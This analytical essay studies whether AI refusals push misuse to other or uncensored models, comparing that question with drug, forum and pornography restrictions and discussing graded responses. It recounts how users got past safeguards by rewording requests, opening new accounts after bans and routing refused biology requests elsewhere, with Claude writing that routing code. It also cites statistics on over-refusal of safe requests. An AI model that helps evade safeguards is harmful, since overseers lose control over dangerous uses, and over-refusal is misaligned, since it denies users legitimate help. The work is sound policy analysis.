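| Person linked to Chinese law enforcement | Planning a smear campaign against a Japanese politician | Reported that the campaign had gone ahead, and asked ChatGPT to edit the report |
| Developers of a platform for biologists | Requests about making a virus more dangerous | Sent such requests to more permissive models and kept using Claude for other work |
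| Bird flu researcher | Experiments to adapt the virus to mammals, on the stronger Claude models | Used weaker Claude models for several weeks |
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Rewrote the story around anonymous sources |
| Chinese police academy student | A report on suppressing dissent | Rephrased the request and got advice that named ten people |

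The smear campaign comes closest to showing that a refusal failed to prevent harm. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found hashtags and cartoons online that matched the report, though hardly anyone had viewed them.

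The user's other reports mentioned local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI could not confirm that the team used them, let alone used one to plan this campaign. People could also have written a plan without AI, since one report claimed that 300 people in the user's province worked on such operations.

OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back. If ChatGPT had also refused to edit reports, the user might have stopped returning, and to OpenAI the refusal would have appeared to work. The case shows the benefit of keeping users where a provider can see them, but it also shows the harm, because ChatGPT edited reports for people who harass dissidents until OpenAI banned the account.

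The biology platform is the clearest case of displacement. It served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, some with links to military institutions. The developers saw Claude's refusals as a fault that annoyed their customers. They first built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Later they built a system that kept sensitive biology questions from reaching Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers described it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

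Anthropic banned the developers in May 2026, but they regained access within days, and the virus research continued. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and work of this kind can also lead to vaccines. It also does not say that the more permissive models were open-weight, so the requests may have gone to another company that could monitor them. More importantly for the argument about uniform refusal, the requests were severe enough that a graded policy would also have refused them, and the developers would have had the same reason to build their fallback.

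The bird flu researcher sent thousands of messages, all to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which have lighter safeguards. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models. Anthropic judged that the two models gave mostly clerical help. Access to a weaker model may have kept this determined user on a monitored service, whereas Andrew Ng's team left when Fable 5 offered them a weaker model. The researcher's greater patience may be due to having already gone to some trouble to get access from a country that Anthropic does not serve.

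In the propaganda case, the user gave up the most aggressive version of the request and stayed with Claude. If the version with anonymous sources was less harmful, this resembles what Bentham hoped an offender would do. But that version may only have been a safer way to make the same accusations.

Banned users seem to open new accounts at least as readily as they move to local models. Besides the case of the biology platform, OpenAI reported that a Russian influence operation came back after a ban, and OpenAI (2025) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who ran several ChatGPT accounts through proxy servers. But a provider can detect only the users who return, so its reports would show this pattern even if most banned users moved to local models.

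None of these people started with a mild request, met a refusal, moved to an unmoderated model and then did something severe there. The nearest case comes from a cybercrime forum, where Michigan Public reports that one member asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls and another recommended Heretic. But the refused request was for help with fraud, which any sensible graded policy would rule out, and it is unclear whether the person took the advice.

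Security companies that investigate attacks from the victim's side could in principle find local models that providers miss. Axios reports that the security company Dream found "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. The phrase is ambiguous, because an agent consists of a model and the software that directs it, and either can be open-source. Several attackers in Anthropic's report used PentAGI, a freely available program for directing attacks, with Claude as the model.

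### Image models and child abuse imagery

Local use is more common for images than for text. Sokhansanj left image generators out of the census partly because they tend to have far fewer parameters than language models, so people routinely run and alter them at home. They are also widely used for fraudulent deepfakes and pornography. A person who wants forbidden images can therefore switch to a small local model more easily, and with less loss of quality, than a person who wants a capable model for hacking.

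Child sexual abuse imagery is a plausible example of dangerous use that gathers on unmoderated models, but hosted services have not kept it out entirely. Michigan Public notes that people have used popular chatbots to produce such images despite the guardrails.

No graded policy would offer a milder version of this material, so the argument about refusals depends on how services treat lawful images. A service that refuses all nudity gives adults who want legal pornography a reason to install a local image generator, and the same program can also make illegal images. Lawful demand helps pay for uncensored tools. 10a Labs found that Venice.ai sells access to two image models made for adult content.

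People who install these tools for legal pornography do not necessarily go on to make abuse images. Someone with a sexual interest in children has a strong reason to install a local model whether or not hosted services allow adult nudity. File dates on seized computers may show when an offender installed an image generator and what they made with it first, but this evidence would cover only offenders. To estimate the risk from refusing lawful images, researchers would also need to know how many people install the same tools and never do anything illegal.

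### Why the records cannot show where most dangerous use happens

Providers publish dozens of detailed cases from hosted models, while those from local models are few and vague. We would expect this whether most offenders used hosted or local models, because a provider can read requests on its own service and nobody can read requests to local models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's data, adding that the more sophisticated offenders may choose open models to avoid being seen.

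Suppose investigators know of 200 dangerous users of hosted models and 10 of local models. The true split depends on how much easier it is to find the users of hosted models.

| Chance of finding a hosted user, compared with a local one | True share of dangerous users on hosted models |
|---|---|
| The same | 95% |
| 20 times as high | 50% |
| 200 times as high | 9% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A provider scans every conversation automatically, but a local user is typically discovered only through an arrest, a careless post or traces left on a victim's computer. A ratio of 20 or more would therefore not be surprising.

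The problem is worse when a provider judges a change of policy. Suppose a provider tightens its rules and sees 100 fewer dangerous users the next month. Its records would look the same whether all 100 had given up or had all moved to local models. A provider that judges its refusals by the misuse left on its own service will therefore tend to overestimate how well they work.

Studies of open models have the opposite bias. 10a Labs searched public sites for signs of uncensored models, so it was bound to find programs whose makers advertise them as malicious. It could not see private projects, which may include both the most dangerous uses and many harmless ones. Combining its figures with the providers' would not cancel the biases, because 10a Labs counted programs while the providers count people.

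Police cases that began without a tip from an AI company would show more fairly which models offenders use. When a fraud victim's complaint starts the investigation, the suspect's chance of being caught depends much less on which model they used. Suspects' devices may hold local models as well as records of hosted accounts, so investigators could count how many suspects used each. Careful offenders would still be under-represented, and they may be more likely to run models locally.

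The same devices could help show whether refusals sent people to unmoderated models. Investigators would look for a refusal by a hosted model shortly before the suspect first downloaded an uncensored one, and check what the suspect had asked for. If the request was for a violent story or a pornographic image, and the crime came later, the case would support the argument against uniform refusal. If the hosted model had refused to help with the crime itself, a more lenient policy on mild requests would probably have made no difference.

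## Drawing on evidence from other restricted markets

Researchers have measured displacement much more thoroughly for drugs, websites and street crime than for AI models. In each case, a restriction's effect on total harm depends on how much of the activity continues elsewhere and how harmful it is there. If half of it continues and each act does as much harm as before, the restriction halves total harm, but if each remaining act does more than twice as much harm as before, total harm rises.

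### Dutch coffee shops

Dutch cannabis policy is the closest parallel to the argument about refusals. According to the European Union's drug agency, EUDA (2019), separating the markets for "soft" and "hard" drugs has been a basic principle of Dutch policy since 1976. The authorities tolerate sales of up to five grams of cannabis at a time in cafés called coffee shops, as long as the shops do not advertise, sell hard drugs, cause a nuisance or admit anyone under 18.

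*Coffee Shops and Compromise*, a report that favours the policy, argues that banning all drugs alike brings together people who use drugs with very different risks. If cannabis buyers can go to a shop that sells nothing stronger, they don't need to meet dealers who sell stronger drugs. A coffee shop is like a hosted model that answers mild requests and refuses severe ones.

Coffee shops seem to keep cannabis buyers away from dealers. Interviewers stopped people on the streets of seven Dutch towns and questioned 773 who had used cannabis in the past month. In the two towns without a coffee shop, buyers got 27% and 49% of their cannabis from coffee shops, presumably in other towns. In the five towns with coffee shops, the figure ranged from 72% to 90%. Users in the two towns without shops were younger on average, but the share bought from coffee shops was still linked to the number of shops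 after the researchers allowed for age and sex.

The age limit is a second comparison, because it effectively refuses the mild product to some people who want it. Buyers under 18 got 57% of their cannabis from coffee shops, compared with 77% for adults, and were more than twice as likely as adults to buy from unlicensed sellers. Many of those sellers also offered other drugs.

The difference from other countries may be large. eTurboNews quotes a figure from *Coffee Shops and Compromise* that 14% of Dutch cannabis users say they can get other drugs from their usual source, compared with 52% in Sweden. But these figures measure access to hard drugs rather than use. *Cannabis use and proximity to coffee shops in the Netherlands* (Wouters, Benschop and colleagues, 2012) surveyed people on nights out and found that living near a coffee shop was not directly linked to using hard drugs, nor was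 it linked to using more cannabis. The hard drug finding counts against the policy's supporters and the cannabis finding against its critics, though people on nights out are not typical of the population.

Critics point out that separating the markets has not made the Dutch cautious about hard drugs. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch youngsters take relatively more drugs than EU peers, says new report* (2017) cites European figures showing that 6.6% of Dutch people aged 15 to 34 had taken ecstasy in the past year, compared with 4.4% in Ireland, which ranked second. They also ranked first for amphetamines and second for cocaine, but only sixth for cannabis. Supporters can reply that countries differ in many other ways, including how easy it is to get ecstasy, and that these figures do not show what the Dutch would have taken without coffee shops. Comparisons across Europe suggest that cannabis users in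 the Netherlands are somewhat less likely than expected to also use cocaine or amphetamines.

Critics also argue that tolerance increased cannabis use itself. Use rose modestly as coffee shops spread and fell modestly as their number declined from about 1,500 in the mid-1990s to 729 in 2005. The evidence for an effect is strongest for the early years, when shops advertised more openly and admitted 16-year-olds. Other researchers think use rises and falls regardless of policy.

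The Dutch cannabis market differs from AI in two relevant ways. Cannabis there stayed expensive because growing it remained illegal, which probably limited the rise in use. A chatbot with relaxed rules gives mild answers almost for free, so mild use could grow more. And a dealer can make money by persuading a cannabis customer to try something stronger, whereas no dealer is involved when someone uses a downloaded model. The Dutch figures may therefore overstate how often easy access to severe answers leads people to ask for them.

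### Bans on Reddit forums

In the summer of 2015, Reddit banned a racist forum and r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing overweight people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) compared 3,347 members of the racist forum and 22,211 members of r/fatpeoplehate with equal numbers of users from similar forums, matched on account age, how much they posted and how other users rated their comments. After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. Members of the racist forum were only slightly more likely than their matches to stop posting (19% against 16%), but 21% deleted their accounts, compared with 13% of their matches.

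Members who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, as measured by a list of terms that the researchers had checked by hand. On a longer list generated by software, hate speech by members of the racist forum fell 59%. Some of this decline was automatic, because the "before" figures included posts in the banned forums.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, avoid this problem by leaving out the banned forums. They studied Reddit's simultaneous ban of about 2,000 forums in June 2020. The most active members of those forums then wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit, while affected users' comments there contained about 20% fewer slurs. The drop in slurs is a much smaller improvement, but better evidence that people changed their behavior.

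These results are encouraging for a provider whose refused users stay. They don't show what happens with people who leave, because both studies covered only Reddit, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may have moved the behaviour to other sites.

Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) followed users to one of those sites, Voat, in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*. Voat was an unmoderated copy of Reddit, so moving there required little more than a new account. They estimate that only 4% of r/fatpeoplehate's 70,739 users left Reddit for Voat and about another 15% used both, while 65% stayed on Reddit and never joined Voat.

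By contrast, 32% of the 24,569 users of r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit banned in 2018, left Reddit for Voat, and only 17% stayed on Reddit without joining Voat. The destination was the same in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that the conspiracy forum mattered more to its members. The exact percentages are less certain, because Monti and colleagues had to assume that any unusual rise in new Voat users after a ban came from the banned forum.

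Both groups became more hostile on Voat. Among users Monti and colleagues could match across the two sites by username, the average share of toxic comments rose from 29% to 36% for r/fatpeoplehate and from 21% to 30% for r/GreatAwakening. Most of these users also posted less, although QAnon followers who had left Reddit completely were almost as active on Voat as they had been on Reddit.

### Communities that built their own sites

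Some banned communities set up their own websites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two of them for 120 days before and after the move. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved in 2020 after Reddit stopped most of them from posting. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships, moved after a ban in 2017.

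Daily posts fell by 55% from their earlier average on the Trump forum and by 73% on the incel forum, and both attracted fewer newcomers. Posts per member rose, but the people who moved had been unusually active to begin with, so the rise need not mean that the bans stirred them up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels by username and found that the typical Trump supporter posted about 43% less after the move, and the typical incel about 31% less.

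The least active quarter of the matched Trump supporters became about twice as active, while the most active quarter fell to about 25% of their earlier level. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when researchers sort people by how much they posted in one period, some of the least active will have been unusually quiet and some of the most active unusually busy. Both groups therefore tend to move towards the average in the next period.

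On the Trump site, the toxic share of posts that mentioned the community's usual targets, such as Democrats, rose by 42% relative to its earlier average. The matched users also became more toxic, so the increase did not come only from milder members staying behind. The incel site showed no clear change in toxicity.

If the 42% increase applied to all posts on the Trump site, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 36%, because only 45% as many posts remained (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). For the move to increase total harm, the average remaining post would have to do more than 2.2 times as much harm as before. That is possible if a few members went on to organise violence, which a count of toxic posts would not detect.

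Evidence from forum bans probably understates how much activity would continue after users moved to an unmoderated AI model. A downloaded model works equally well if nobody else uses it, whereas a forum that moves to a new site becomes less useful when most of its members stay behind, and it has trouble attracting newcomers.

### The removal of Parler

A ban on a whole platform had a weaker effect than these bans on forums. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, and the site stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi et al., 2023) compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks instead, all of them volunteers who let the ratings company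 Nielsen track their computers or phones.

| Change in the chance of daily use | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe networks together | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users already had free alternatives with established audiences, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. Nielsen's data also include people who only read or watch, whereas the forum studies counted posts. That may explain some of the difference, because someone who moved to a new site and only read there would appear in the forum studies to have given up. However, the period was exceptionally tense, and the comparison relies on a few hundred people.

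Evidence on banning individuals is mixed. The finding in the title of *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) suggests that influencers cannot take their whole audience with them. But *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an earlier analysis in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic after joining Gab. Refused chatbot users are more like the second group because they have no audience to lose.

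### Age checks on pornography sites

Pornography is a better comparison with chatbots because people use it alone. Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, notes that many sites instead blocked all visitors, including adults, in many of the affected states. Pornhub, the largest site, did this. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

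*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied how age-verification laws affected Google searches. It compared each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of other states whose searches had followed the same pattern before the law. An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reports that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51% and searches for a site that did not comply were up 48%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, also rose.

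The two percentages do not establish that nearly everyone switched sites, because they have different starting points and searches do not measure time spent on a site. Google also estimates location from IP addresses, so someone who used a VPN to reach Pornhub would be missing from their own state's figures.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured time directly. They used browsing records from a changing panel of about 550,000 Americans, which show a person's home state even when they use a VPN. They compared people in states where Pornhub closed with people in states where it had not closed, before and after each closure. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites:

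- about 50 were on sites that never introduced restrictions
- about 30 continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs
- about 10 moved to unrestricted sites
- about 10 stopped

The restrictions therefore affected about 50 hours of viewing, of which only a fifth moved to another site and a fifth stopped. If time on the restricted sites is as harmful as before, total harm would rise only if time on the new sites were more than twice as harmful. Brown and colleagues did not compare what people watched, so nobody knows whether time on the new sites was more harmful.

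Using a VPN is like rewording a refused request or opening a second account, because the user gets around the restriction but stays on the same service, where the company can still see some of what they do. VPN use was three times as common as switching sites, even though switching was free and immediate. People who switched went almost entirely to XVideos and XNXX, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to obscure sites outside the top 25. By analogy, a user refused by one chatbot may be much more likely to try another well-known chatbot than to look for an uncensored model.

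Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely than those aged 25 to 44 to cut back, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If technical skill explains this, users who can program would also be harder to stop with refusals than the average user.

Brown and colleagues' estimates cover only the first two months after each closure and exclude private browsing, which many people use for pornography. Each closure also removed a whole site, so a single chatbot refusal should drive away fewer people.

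### When displacement cancelled the benefit

The clearest case of displacement causing serious harm involves the painkiller OxyContin. In August 2010, its manufacturer replaced the original pills with a version that was harder to crush, and so harder to snort or inject, but that patients could still take for pain. The new pill resembles a chatbot that refuses some uses and allows others. People who wanted the blocked use could readily turn to heroin instead.

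*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising that same month and heroin deaths began climbing the next. Heroin deaths grew more in places with better prior access to heroin and opioids, which makes a nationwide coincidence less likely. A heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, so total deaths did not fall. According to the Bangor Daily News article *How an abuse deterrent drug created the heroin epidemic* (2017), a separate working paper also found that the new pill was by far the largest cause of the shift to heroin.

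Some people who misused OxyContin may have stopped instead of switching. But displacement can cancel the benefit of a restriction even when many people stop, if the substitute is dangerous enough. For example, if half stopped and the other half moved to a drug that was twice as likely to kill them, total deaths would stay the same.

This case differs from that of chatbots in two ways. Many OxyContin users were dependent on opioids, whereas most people can do without a violent story. Heroin was also a more dangerous substitute, whereas an erotic story is no more harmful from an uncensored model than from a hosted one.

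The timing of the shift is more relevant. It began within about a month because heroin was already widely available, as uncensored models are now. In a research brief on the same study, Evans, Lieber and Power conclude that ready substitutes can easily undo the benefits of a product designed to deter abuse.

### What happens when police target one area

Research on policing shows that enforcement in one place does not inevitably displace crime to another. Hot spots policing concentrates officers on the few streets or buildings where most crime happens. Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) reviews 65 studies containing 78 tests and finds small but meaningful reductions in crime at the targeted places. Crime in neighbouring areas was more likely to fall than to rise.

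Studying only the neighbouring streets could miss offenders who travel further. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* therefore reviews 43 studies of measures covering larger areas, and again finds that displacement was uncommon. Most of these studies could still miss a move to another state, as in the research on California's three-strikes law.

Crime may also fall in nearby areas because offenders do not know exactly where the extra patrols end. Refusals by one hosted chatbot could have a similar effect on the use of others, if a person refused by one assumes that the rest will refuse too. This could not happen with a model on the user's own machine, because the user knows that no provider is watching.

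Offenders also adapt to enforcement. EGAP's *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing* describes a crackdown on drunk driving in India in which drivers learned where the checkpoints were and changed their behaviour. Chatbot users can find out what a model refuses even more easily. It is also harder for burglars to move elsewhere, because they need to know an area and find suitable targets there, while a downloaded model can be used anywhere. The policing results are therefore a good reason not to assume that every refused user leaves, but they are weak evidence of how many do.

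### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases with refusals by AI models. The entries for switching cost are rough judgements, because few of the studies measured it.

| Restriction | Quality of the substitute | Switching cost | Share displaced | Change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No local coffee shop | Same drug, illegal seller | Low | 51–73% of cannabis came from other sources, against 10–28% in towns with shops | More contact with sellers of hard drugs; no clear effect on hard drug use |
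| r/fatpeoplehate ban | Similar site, fewer people | Very low | 4% left for Voat; about 15% used both sites | Toxic share of comments rose from 29% to 36% |
| r/GreatAwakening ban | Similar site, fewer people | Very low | 32% left for Voat; many others used both sites | Toxic share rose from 21% to 30% |
| Trump and incel forums' moves | New site with the same purpose | Very low for members | Daily posts fell by 55% and 73% | More toxic on the Trump site; no clear change on the incel site |
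| Parler's removal | Established rival networks | Very low | Roughly all activity | Not measured |
| Pornhub and other sites' restrictions | Nearly identical | Very low, or the cost of a VPN | About 20% of affected time moved to other sites; about 60% stayed through VPNs | Not measured |
| OxyContin's new pill | Strong substitute, more dangerous | Low where heroin was common | Unknown share of users | Heroin deaths cancelled out the opioid deaths prevented |
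| Hot spots policing | Depends on nearby targets | Low to moderate | Usually small; nearby crime often falls | Not reported |
| Refusals by hosted AI models | Close for fiction, worse for long technical work | Minutes with a host, hours on rented hardware | Not measured | Not measured |

As the switching-cost model predicts, a good substitute that people can easily reach makes large displacement possible, though not certain. Both Reddit communities could join Voat equally easily, yet QAnon followers were eight times as likely as r/fatpeoplehate users to leave Reddit for it. How much people want the forbidden thing therefore matters at least as much as how easily they can get it elsewhere.

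When a hosted model refuses a mild request, switching scores high on ease, because the user can find a good substitute within minutes and move to it alone. Most refused users probably score low on attachment, because they wanted many other things from the chatbot. People who role-play every day, or whose job involves malicious code, are more like the QAnon followers.

The scope of the restriction also matters. Parler's users lost the whole service, while someone whose request a chatbot refuses loses one answer. But the OxyContin case shows that blocking a single use can cause just as much displacement among people who wanted the product mainly for that use.

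Together, the cases suggest that an occasional refusal would send at most a few per cent of users to another service. If a provider refuses a whole category, perhaps a fifth or more of the people who regularly want it would leave. These figures are guesses based on other markets. The pornography results suggest that most of those who leave would go to another large provider, so the share who turn to unmoderated models should be smaller.

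The cases provide less evidence about severity. Where researchers measured toxicity after users moved, it either rose by about a quarter to two-fifths or showed no clear change. A similar increase in insults would matter little if most users stayed behind, but these averages cannot rule out a small increase in catastrophic misuse. The Dutch surveys are the closest test of whether people who want something mild go on to something severe. They found a large difference in access but no clear difference in use.

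## Choosing a response and a penalty for each level of severity

A Dutch coffee shop sells cannabis and refuses to sell anything stronger. An AI provider can draw finer distinctions by varying how much detail an answer gives, which model writes it and who receives it. It can also close a user's account, which, unlike a refusal, takes away something the user already had.

### Sorting requests by harm and by what an answer adds

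A good measure of a request's severity combines the worst harm that an answer could plausibly lead to with how much the answer adds to what the user could get elsewhere. The request's topic is a poor guide by comparison. What the answer adds matters because refusing to repeat a dangerous fact that is in every textbook doesn't protect anyone.

Anthropic uses both measures for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. After restoring the model in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories it wants the classifiers to tell apart. An exploit here is code that attacks a program through a flaw in it.

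| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it has vetted |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
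| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The benign list includes responding to a break-in, but Hugging Face could not get Anthropic's models to do this work that same month. Good categories are therefore not enough if the classifier cannot apply them.

Finding software flaws appears in two categories, depending only on how much the model's answer adds to what other tools can find. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before any other tool would have helped attackers a great deal, but the same answer would not help them today because every scanner detects the flaw. A provider therefore has to reclassify requests as other tools improve.

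Providers do not always follow this principle. The American government issued its order against Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic then found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It still trained a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more coding requests that are harmless. Fable 5's answers added little to what other models could provide, so by that measure the block did not justify the extra false alarms. Anthropic was trying to get the order lifted, which may explain its decision better than the risk does.

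*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact scale for one kind of request, the proof of concept. A proof of concept demonstrates that a flaw is real, which a defender may need to test a repair and an attacker may need to build an exploit. The paper scores each demonstration by how much work would remain to turn it into an attack. At level 1, it shows only that the flaw is reachable. At level 2, it gives an attacker a limited effect, at level 3 a powerful and reusable one, and at level 4 a working attack or something very close to it.

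Even experts found the scale hard to apply. Three security researchers scored each demonstration, and pairs of scores matched exactly only 52.5% of the time. In 82.4% of pairs, both scores fell on the same side of the line between levels 2 and 3. Bentham warned against distinctions too fine for people to perceive, and here his warning applies to the people who enforce the scale. A provider should probably use a few broad levels and focus on getting the most important boundary right.

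Current models get that boundary wrong. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models and counted analysis and demonstrations at levels 1 and 2 as safe. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. On the tasks where the researchers could check the results, those models succeeded at 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones. Defenders and attackers whom a closed model refuses can therefore often get a correct answer from an open-weight model.

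### Full answers and partial ones

The provider can answer a request in full if it is harmless or the answer adds nothing. Partial compliance is the mildest restriction between a full answer and no answer.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to different ways a chatbot can refuse or answer. Each of 480 Americans judged eight exchanges with a chatbot, 3,840 in total. Before each exchange, the participant read a question and a harmless or malicious motive to imagine having. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might want them for a coffee-table book or might want to offend people. The participant then saw a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, a partial answer or a full answer.

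Participants liked full answers best, whatever their motive, and partial compliance second best. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Overall, the assigned motive hardly affected the ratings.

These ratings are only indirect evidence of whether people would leave. The participants were role-playing, saw a single prewritten reply each time and had no other model to switch to. The questions were also chosen to look harmless. Someone who has spent an hour trying to get working code may be much less satisfied with a general answer than someone who asked for a joke.

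The switching-cost model gives a rough estimate of how good partial answers have to be to keep users from switching. In the example with 1,000 users, the casual users valued full answers to their mild requests at 60, and the unmoderated model gave them 48 for the same requests plus 8 for severe ones. If partial answers from the hosted model are worth *v*, switching gains these users 56 − *v*. They stay if *v* is at least 16 (just over a quarter of the value of full answers) when the switching cost is 40, and at least 36 (60%) when it is 20. Partial compliance therefore keeps fewer people as switching gets easier.

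Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a vague or incomplete reply that appears cooperative, with no indication that anything has been left out. This also has a drawback, because a user who does not realise that something is missing may think the model is incompetent or act on incomplete advice. Telling the user what the answer omits would be more honest, but the experiment does not show whether people would like that version as much.

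OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers of this more open kind. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models were trained to comply or refuse based on the request, which made them easy to get around. One of them, o3, gave full technical details on setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

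In safe-completion training, the reward depends on the answer instead. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. The model then generates its own answers, and two automated graders score each one from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*). The reward is *h* × *s*.

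Some invented scores show what multiplying helpfulness by safety encourages. A complete recipe for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1. A slightly too detailed answer that scores 0.9 and 0.5 earns 0.45, while a useful general answer that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. The general answer earns the most, and a small violation reduces the reward less than a large one.

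OpenAI counts an answer as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For example, the model may give a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not instructions for stealing a particular car. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic and collected four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The experimental model trained with safe completions was safer than the other on requests with both good and bad uses, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. Across the comparisons, the models trained with safe completions gave more helpful answers, and their remaining safety failures were less severe.

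That last result resembles marginal deterrence applied to the model. If training penalized every violation equally, it would not steer the model away from major violations toward minor ones. But the fall in severity could also come from other parts of the method, such as the examples of general answers. OpenAI wrote the policy and ran the tests that measured it, and it did not test whether users stayed.

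Partial compliance is still uncommon. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and found that they complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%. When they did not comply, 39% of the replies included some safer substitute. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crime and 47% of requests for specialised advice. Providers thus already grade their responses to some extent, but they mostly vary whether the model answers and seldom how much it tells.

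A provider cannot measure this with a refusal rate. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, found that models with similar refusal rates could differ greatly in how often they gave partial answers. Counting partial answers can also mislead, because only 32.4% of those from one group of models cited a safety concern, and the rest may have been incomplete for other reasons. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious than safe completions because it keeps the refusal, but it adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Such a reply may be more pleasant, but it keeps users only if they find the alternatives useful.

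### When partial answers add up to a severe one

The strongest objection to partial compliance is that a user can assemble a dangerous answer from several permitted ones. Saebo and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much an intermediate result helps. They asked two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to build exploits with and without a ready-made demonstration of the flaw.

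| Level of the demonstration | DeepSeek without it | DeepSeek with it | MiMo without it | MiMo with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The demonstrations also greatly reduced the amount of text the models had to process. But on nine tasks at level 1, neither model succeeded even with a demonstration. Withholding the final step is therefore a reasonable safeguard when most of the difficulty lies in that step. It is a weak one when the partial answer contains the hard part, because an attacker could get that part from a hosted model and finish the job with an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's.

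For code, where this risk is greatest, a provider can judge the whole conversation, or everything an account has asked for in recent weeks. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread across many requests. This does not help if someone divides the work between accounts or providers.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

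A provider can send a request to a less capable model instead of giving a less detailed answer. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and argued that a reply from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience" than a refusal. The user still gets an answer, and someone who wants help with an attack gets no more than the weaker model can give.

The experience of Andrew Ng's team suggests that a fallback model keeps users only if it is at least as good as what they could use instead. For computer attacks, the fallback can be no more than four to seven months behind the leading closed models. It also has to answer users' requests, and Opus often failed to answer Hugging Face's.

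Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes details that affect whether people stay. The classifiers check files and search results as well as what the user types, so malicious code in a log can trigger a fallback. The weaker model then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up the fallback themselves, or they get no answer. An automated security system may therefore be refused when a person using the website would get a reply from the weaker model.

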